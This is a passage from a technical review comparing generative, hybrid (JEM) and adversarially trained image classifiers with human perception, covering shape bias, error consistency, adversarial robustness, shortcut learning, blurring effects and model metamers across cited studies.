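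The purely generative network ($\alpha=1$) was also at a disadvantage because nothing in its training taught it which output belongs to which class. A JEM's density depends only on the sum of the exponentials of its logits, so swapping the outputs for "cat" and "truck" leaves it unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that they never trained this network's classification outputs, and they left it out of one shape-bias test because its scores were unreliable. The network could not have done well on any benchmark that required a label, including the tests with distorted photographs, conflicting cues and human disagreement.

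Gloss and image similarity are fairer tests of the purely generative network, because the researchers measured both from the network's internal features. For gloss, they trained a separate linear classifier on those features, and the purely generative network still did noticeably worse than the networks trained on a mix of objectives. This supports the idea that a mix works best, but the evidence comes from synthetic images of bumpy surfaces.

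In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, shape bias instead rose steadily with $\alpha$, reaching nearly 0.7 in the best mixtures, compared with about 0.96 for people. If shape bias were the only measure, the best network would be the most generative one that could still classify. The reported optimal $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.6 apparently also reflects accuracy, since the researchers plotted the two measures together and calculated each network's distance from people. Accuracy falls when the label loss has too little weight, so combining the measures favors intermediate values of $\alpha$.

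The researchers argue that the rise occurs because textures are enough to predict a label, whereas a density model must assign high probability to coherent whole images. To test this, they moved images with conflicting cues toward higher density before classifying them. This increased shape bias when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or more and had almost no effect when it was 0, which shows that the density itself favored shape in the networks with the higher $\alpha$ values. However, the procedure also removed fine texture, and low-pass filtering alone can reproduce part of the shape bias credited to generative models.

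A simpler explanation for the result on the human-disagreement benchmark is that the density term may have improved the score mostly by making the network less overconfident. Suppose 80 percent of people call a picture a cat and 20 percent a dog. A network that assigns 99.9 percent to "cat" and 0.1 percent to "dog" has a cross-entropy of 1.38 against those answers. One that assigns 90 and 10 percent scores 0.54, which is much better, even if both networks use the same features. Grathwohl and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-100 that a JEM's confidence matched its accuracy far better than an ordinary network's did. Rescaling every network's confidence before the comparison would show how much of the advantage remains.

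In the four benchmarks that used ImageNet, the networks received codes from a pretrained VAE with fixed weights, because training a JEM on full-sized photographs required too much computation. Even the network with $\alpha=0$ therefore depended on generative training, since the VAE had learned its features with a reconstruction loss. The eleven networks can still be compared with one another, because they all had the same encoder and the VAE's features did worse without a JEM on top. Comparisons with an ordinary ResNet-50, however, change more than the objective. The maps of influential regions also had to pass back through the VAE's decoder, which could have made them look more like parts of objects.

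### Robustness as a rival explanation

The results at the label-only end are the strongest evidence so far that a generative term *helps*. With the same architecture and data, adding a density term brought the networks closer to people on all six benchmarks. But the density term also changes how robust a network is, and that change could explain the result.

Grathwohl and colleagues found that adding the density term made a classifier considerably more robust than ordinary training did, though less robust than adversarial training did at many attack sizes. They tested it without the extra sampling steps that can clean up an attacked image, so the effect came from training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that, under the same attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier kept 0.06 percent accuracy, the original JEM 7.3 percent and an adversarially trained network 55.1 percent. SADAJEM,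 a later JEM, kept 43.6 percent without training on attacks, so a density term can account for a large share of what adversarial training achieves.

Croce and colleagues found that robustness improves agreement with people's judgments of image similarity even without a density term. A mixed JEM might likewise do better than a label-only network on the patch comparisons because it is more robust.

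An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a label-only network adversarially until it is as robust as the best mixture, then comparing both on the same six benchmarks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports no such comparison. Its discussion of the results does not mention adversarially trained networks, although the collection it used to measure error consistency includes results for some. If the robust network matched the mixture, the density term would still have helped, but only by increasing robustness, which classifiers can gain without one. If the mixture still did better, that would show that modeling images adds something that robustness does not.

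Some evidence suggests that adversarial training and a generative term are not interchangeable, at least for resisting attacks. *Your Classifier Can Do More* combines adversarial training with density terms for both real and attacked images. The resulting network kept 66.1 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 55.1 percent for adversarial training alone under the same attack. The researchers did not compare the network's features or mistakes with those of people.

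## Classifiers built from generative models, compared with robust ones and with people

A JEM mixture learns partly from labels and partly from the distribution of images, so its features could come from either. A *generative classifier* relies more fully on its model of images, because it picks the label that makes the input most probable under that model. If modeling the whole input gives a classifier salient features, the effect should be clearest in generative classifiers.

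### Choosing a label with Bayes' rule

A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image given its label, and uses Bayes' rule to get the probability of each label:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

If all labels are equally common, the classifier picks the label with the highest $p(x\mid y)$. A VAE cannot compute this probability exactly, but the negative of its training loss is a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$, and the classifier can use that bound instead.

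Suppose one VAE models zebras and another models horses, and both have decoders of width 1, so the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. The zebra VAE reconstructs a photograph with a squared error of 40 and a Kullback–Leibler term of 5. Its bound is $-(20+5)=-25$, omitting a constant both VAEs share. For the same photograph, the horse VAE has a squared error of 46 and a Kullback–Leibler term of 4, so its bound is $-27$. The probability of "zebra" is then $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 percent.

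A difference too small to see can reverse this decision. If the horse VAE reconstructed grass slightly better, lowering its squared error by a total of 6 across 10,000 background pixels, its bound would rise to $-24$ and the classifier would choose "horse" with 73 percent probability. Bayes' rule makes the classifier use the whole image, but it gives the stripes no special importance.

A diffusion model classifies by removing noise. The classifier adds random noise to the image, denoises it once for each label, and picks the label that gives the smallest average error:

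$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, $\tilde x$ is the denoised version, and $w_t$ is the weight for that noise level. If three draws of noise give errors of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.27 for "zebra" and 0.22, 0.30 and 0.32 for "horse", the averages are 0.26 and 0.28, so the method chooses "zebra". The second draw alone would have favored "horse", so the method needs many draws, each repeated for every label, which makes it slow.

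In theory, a perfect generative classifier has no advantage over a perfect classifier trained on labels, because both give every label its true probability. In the example with one strong feature and 900 weak ones, Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities gives the same weights as cross-entropy training, so the generative classifier fails just as badly when an adversary shifts the weak features. If generative classifiers rely more on salient features in practice, the reason must be the errors they make with limited data and imperfect models.

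### VAEs that recognize digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one per digit, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. An attacker can fool a VAE's encoder as easily as any other network, so to classify an image they tried 8,000 random codes in each VAE instead of using the encoder, then improved the best code with 50 steps of gradient descent.

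The classifier was 99.0 percent accurate. The table shows the median size of the smallest change that fooled each classifier, measured in three ways, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Total distance | Largest change to any pixel | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbor | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
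| One VAE per digit | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |

The adversarially trained network came from Mądry's group, which trained it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It resisted those changes best, but it took fewer altered pixels to fool it than to fool the ordinary CNN. Schott and colleagues point out that pixels in MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, so rounding them removes most changes smaller than 0.5. An ordinary CNN with rounded inputs kept 64 percent accuracy under changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The invariance argument for robust training applies only to the changes allowed in training, and on MNIST a network can become invariant to these without learning much about digits.

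The images that fooled the VAEs often looked like something between two digits, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network had clearly visible changes that made little sense to a person. The researchers judged this themselves, but they showed a randomly chosen example for each digit.

The VAEs are robust because the score for each digit depends mainly on the distance between the image and the closest image the decoder can produce. If an attacker moves the image by 0.5, that distance can change by at most 0.5. Schott and colleagues used this to prove that, on average, no change smaller than 0.69 could alter the classifier's answer. Fooling a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares an image's pixels with stored examples and learns no features, also took larger total changes than fooling the ordinary CNN, and some of the images that fooled it looked like something between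 two digits. On MNIST, much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing images by distance in pixels.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) used a faster method, estimating $p(x\mid y)$ from ten codes drawn from the encoder. They built seven classifiers from the same kinds of parts, four that used Bayes' rule and three that predicted the label directly. All exceeded 98 percent accuracy on MNIST, and the four generative classifiers were generally more robust. Many of the digits that fooled them were also ambiguous to people.

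One of the three direct classifiers also learned a model of the images during training, but it was less robust than the four that used Bayes' rule. In this comparison, the added robustness depended on using the generative model to choose the label, not just on including a generative term in the loss.

Both methods did poorly on photographs. Schott and colleagues reached only 54 percent on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary test, and two of the generative classifiers from Li, Bradshaw and Sharma stayed below 50 percent. A much deeper generative model that predicts one pixel at a time reached 72.4 percent, far below the roughly 93 percent of ordinary networks. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma therefore ran their robustness tests on only two of the ten classes, airplanes and frogs. To classify all ten, they had the VAEs model the features of a label-trained network instead of pixels. This brought accuracy to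 about 90 percent and made the classifier more robust than that network alone, but the features it used had been learned from labels.

### How little the label matters to a generative model

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* why generative classifiers struggle with photographs. Maximum-likelihood training maximizes $\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)$. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the label and guesses loses only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, while the log-probability of the image is in the thousands. Modelling the grass in a photograph slightly better can therefore raise the likelihood more than correctly identifying the animal standing on it.

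They tested this with *flow models*, invertible networks that can compute the probability of an image exactly. When trained only to maximize likelihood, the flow model was 96.9 percent accurate on MNIST and 56.8 percent on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised these figures to 99.0 and 83.2 percent but made the model fit the CIFAR-10 photographs slightly worse. The generative classifier therefore needed a classification loss to classify photographs reasonably well.

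Even an accurate generative classifier assigns an image only a slightly lower log-probability when the label is wrong. If an image's log-probability is 14 higher with the correct label than with any other, the classifier is more than 99.999 percent confident in that label. But 14 is tiny compared with how much log-probability varies between photographs. Fetaya and colleagues found that pairing test images with the most likely wrong label hardly changed the distribution of their log-probabilities.

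This undermines the hope that a generative classifier could reject adversarial images as improbable. Fetaya and colleagues tried an attack that starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves toward the image under attack, staying probable enough to avoid rejection. It never succeeded on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR-10. The flow model gave blends of two digits a low probability, as it should, but it gave blends of two photographs a higher probability than real photographs.

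They also proved that a nearly perfect generative model does not guarantee robustness. In their construction, nearly all of one class lies in a thin shell around a ball, and the model spreads that class evenly over the ball and the shell. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, a shell whose outer radius is just 1 percent larger than the ball's holds almost all of the combined volume, so the model is almost exactly right. But the model gives that class too little probability inside the ball and assigns points there to the other class. An attacker can change the label the model gives to nearly half of all images by pushing them a short way inward, and the model gives the altered images a higher probability than the originals.

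### Shortcuts and consistent features

Much better generative models have since become available. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Li, Kumar and Pathak classify images with diffusion models and text with a language model that predicts a comment word by word after a marker for its label. They trained these and ordinary classifiers from scratch on five datasets, each with a *shortcut*, a feature that usually goes with the label but doesn't on part of the test data. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the kind of bird. In CelebA, almost no men are blond, so a classifier can partly predict hair color from gender.

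The table gives accuracy on familiar data, which resembles the training data, and on shifted data, which is either the group where the classifier does worst or data from a new source:

| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
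| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on shifted data every time, and beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts. On CelebA, they beat the best of these methods by only half a point, and that method was more accurate on familiar data. The gain on CivilComments came with a loss of almost 11 points on familiar data.

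The diffusion model was about fifteen times the size of the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. The comparison on text controls for size, because Li, Kumar and Pathak trained one network in three ways on CivilComments by moving the label token. The network reached 35.7 percent accuracy on the worst group when it predicted only the label, 35.4 percent when it learned to predict the comment's words and then the label, and 61.4 percent when it predicted the words given the label and classified by Bayes' rule. Modeling the input as an extra task therefore did not reduce the reliance on shortcuts. This agrees with the digit experiments of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, although text may differ from images in this respect.

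Li, Kumar and Pathak suggest that an ordinary classifier stops learning from most examples once it can label them confidently using a shortcut, while a generative model always has more of the input left to model. On CivilComments, they found that the gradients that update the ordinary classifier soon vanished for examples where the shortcut worked, but the generative classifier's did not.

They studied which features a generative classifier relies on in a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A core feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ within each class. A shortcut feature equals $yB$ in 90 percent of examples and $-yB$ in the rest, and about a thousand other features are noise. They compared *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), a generative method that fits a normal distribution to each class with a shared covariance, with logistic regression, a discriminative method.

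With unlimited data, LDA weights each of these features in proportion to the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For $\sigma=0.15$ and $B=1$, this gives the core feature a relative weight of $1/0.0225=44$ and the shortcut $0.8/0.36=2.2$. For $\sigma=0.6$, the core feature's weight falls to 2.8, only slightly more than the shortcut's. These weights fit the results of Li, Kumar and Pathak. With $\sigma=0.15$, LDA almost ignored the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With $\sigma=0.6$, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

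The result also depended on how much the noisy features varied. When they varied a lot, logistic regression overfitted to them and LDA did better on both familiar and shifted data. When they varied little, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on familiar data and LDA on shifted data. Neither approach is better in general. LDA, the generative one, does better when the core feature is very consistent within each class or when there is a lot of noise to overfit.

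People don't necessarily notice a feature just because it is consistent. In the example with 900 weak features, LDA would give the strong feature a weight of 0.84 and the sum of the weak ones 0.53, so it relies on the strong feature much more than cross-entropy training does. But LDA's accuracy still falls from 99.6 to 7.4 percent when an adversary shifts the weak features. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, which people can see. A classifier that avoids this shortcut depends less on the background, but it may still use patterns that people can't see. The comparison included no adversarially trained networks.

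### Diffusion models and human errors

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, directly compared generative classifiers with people. They used three large text-to-image models: Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, and Parti, which predicts an image piece by piece. None had been trained to classify. To classify a picture, they measured how well each model could account for it given the text "A bad photo of a dog", then repeated this for every other class. The test used 17 sets of altered pictures, such as silhouettes, sketches and blurred or noisy photographs, which 90 people had already labeled in a laboratory.

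The key measure here is error consistency, which equals

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, such as 0.68 for two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time. If those two match on 80 percent of images, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or 0.375.

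| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 text prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

People averaged a shape bias of 96 percent, and all three generative classifiers came close to that. On error consistency, a more demanding test, only Imagen beat the best discriminative networks. Stable Diffusion tied with ViT-22B, and Parti did worse than CLIP. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the three models also differ in size, training data and text encoder.

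They suspected that diffusion training makes a model ignore fine texture, since noise hides fine detail first. To test this without a generative model, they trained a ResNet-50 to classify images with the kind of noise used in diffusion training. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 percent, and to 78 percent when the test images also contained noise. Training on noisy images is a robustness objective, so much of the effect on shape bias does not require a generative loss. But noise in the test images also lowered error consistency, which measures how closely the network's errors match people's, to 0.18, below that of the ordinary ResNet-50.

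### Blurring a discriminative network's input

Imagen also differs from the other models in its input resolution. Jaini and colleagues used its base model, which takes images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture to that size removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked whether this step alone could explain Imagen's results. They took a CLIP model, which has no generative loss, and changed only the test images, either shrinking each one to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it again, or blurring it.

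| Observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 0.71 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunk and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 0.72 |

Without further training, the blurred CLIP model overtook Imagen and halved the remaining gap with people. Blurring also raised error consistency in nearly all the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tested, but too much blur lowered it again. An ordinary ResNet-101 with blurred input reached a shape bias of 80 percent, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 trained and tested with noise.

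They also optimized which spatial frequencies a filter passed, to match people's errors. The filter kept mainly low frequencies and reached an error consistency of 0.38. This figure is probably a little high because they fitted the filter to the same images and human answers they used for the test, but simple blurring did almost as well.

The likely reason is that the networks received fine detail that people mostly couldn't see. Each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is much less sensitive to fine detail at such short durations. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the images using 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity, CLIP reached 0.365, about the same as with the best blur.

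Blurring raised CLIP's error consistency with people while lowering its accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. The lower accuracy alone does not explain the improvement. Very high accuracy limits error consistency, because a classifier that makes no mistakes cannot share any with people, but random extra mistakes would not have raised the score. Blurring must have made CLIP fail more often on the pictures that people also got wrong.

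These results remove the best evidence that generative training leads to human-like errors, but they don't fully explain how generative classifiers behave. Wolff and colleagues changed CLIP's input and left Imagen as it was, so they showed that shrinking the images is enough to produce such scores, but not that it caused Imagen's. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti 256 by 256, yet both had a shape bias above 90 percent. Something other than shrinking must explain this. For Stable Diffusion it is perhaps noise, but Parti is not a diffusion model. Since neither model made more human-like errors than CLIP, their shape bias is weak evidence of human-like features.

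The later paper *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* cites the confound as a reason to vary the objective within a single architecture. According to the paper, Linhardt and colleagues found in 2024 that the features of latent diffusion models agreed with people no better than those of standard ImageNet classifiers in picking the odd one out from a set of images.

### Images on which classifiers disagree

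Ordinary test images are a poor way to compare accurate classifiers, because the classifiers mostly agree on them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore generated images to make two classifiers disagree. Starting from noise, they changed the pixels until classifier $A$ confidently found a 7 and no 3, while classifier $B$ confidently found a 3 and no 7. At most one classifier can match what a person sees in such an image. The researchers then asked people how likely each class was to be present and measured how well every classifier predicted the answers.

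They compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits, using 720 controversial images, 100 ordinary ones and 30 participants. The VAE-based classifier of Schott and colleagues predicted people's answers best. A very simple generative model that blurs together stored training images came second, followed by a capsule network that chose the class giving the best reconstruction, and then a network adversarially trained to resist changes of limited total size. The remaining classifiers, all discriminative, did significantly worse.

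The comparison tested the capsule network in two ways. When it chose its answer in the usual way, it was among the worse classifiers, even though its standard training includes a reconstruction loss. It agreed with people much better when it classified by reconstruction. This is another case in which using a generative model to classify mattered more than adding a generative term to the training loss.

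The second experiment used CIFAR-10, with seven classifiers and 60 participants. Golan and colleagues replaced the VAE-based classifier with a JEM because VAE-based classifiers do not work well on photographs. The JEM ranked first, followed by two adversarially trained networks and then ordinary networks. The simple generative model, which had been second best on digits, came last. Its success on digits had depended on pixel distance being a good guide to what people see, which it is not for photographs.

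On the controversial images alone, the JEM and the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly. The JEM's lead came from the ordinary photographs, where the adversarially trained networks may have been at a disadvantage because robust training usually lowers accuracy. An ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet did best on those photographs, just as discriminative networks had done better than the VAE-based classifier on ordinary digits.

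The JEM had the same architecture as one of the ordinary networks, so the density term probably improved its agreement with people. But Golan and colleagues also let the JEM adjust each image toward higher probability for 20 steps before classifying it, and no other network got this help. The adversarially trained networks had a different architecture from the JEM. None of the classifiers predicted a participant's answers as well as the other participants' answers did.

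### Images that a network treats as equivalent

The most careful test of robust networks with people is in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). A *metamer* for a network is an image that produces nearly the same activity in one of its layers as a given photograph. Feather and colleagues made metamers from noise, much as Engstrom's group had recovered images from representations. They then asked people who had not seen the original photographs to assign each metamer to one of sixteen categories. This avoids the main weakness of earlier work on pictures from robust networks, which was that the researchers had mostly judged the pictures themselves.

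People could recognize metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks, but they did hardly better than guessing with those from the last layers. Results were no better for joint-embedding networks, which learn without labels, or for networks trained on images with altered textures, which increases shape bias. A network can therefore rely more on shape than on texture and still respond to unrecognizable noise in the same way as to a photograph of a dog.

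Adversarial training made metamers from the late layers easier to recognize in every network that Feather and colleagues tried, though never as easy to recognize as the photographs. Training with random changes of the same size had no such effect. The networks that produced recognizable images with randomized smoothing had trained on much stronger noise, so the two results are consistent. Adding a smoothness penalty while making an ordinary network's metamers made them somewhat easier to recognize, but less so than adversarial training did.

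Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution. The other began with fixed filters modeled on the brain's visual cortex, with noise added to the filters' output during training. People recognized the first version's metamers much more often, especially those from its middle layers. So robustness alone cannot explain why adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, and architecture can produce part of the same effect.

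Other networks could usually recognize the metamers that people could recognize. This suggests that an ordinary network is insensitive to some differences between images that other networks detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies. Feather and colleagues did not compare these networks with generative classifiers, so it is unknown whether people would more easily recognize the metamers of a diffusion-based classifier or a JEM.
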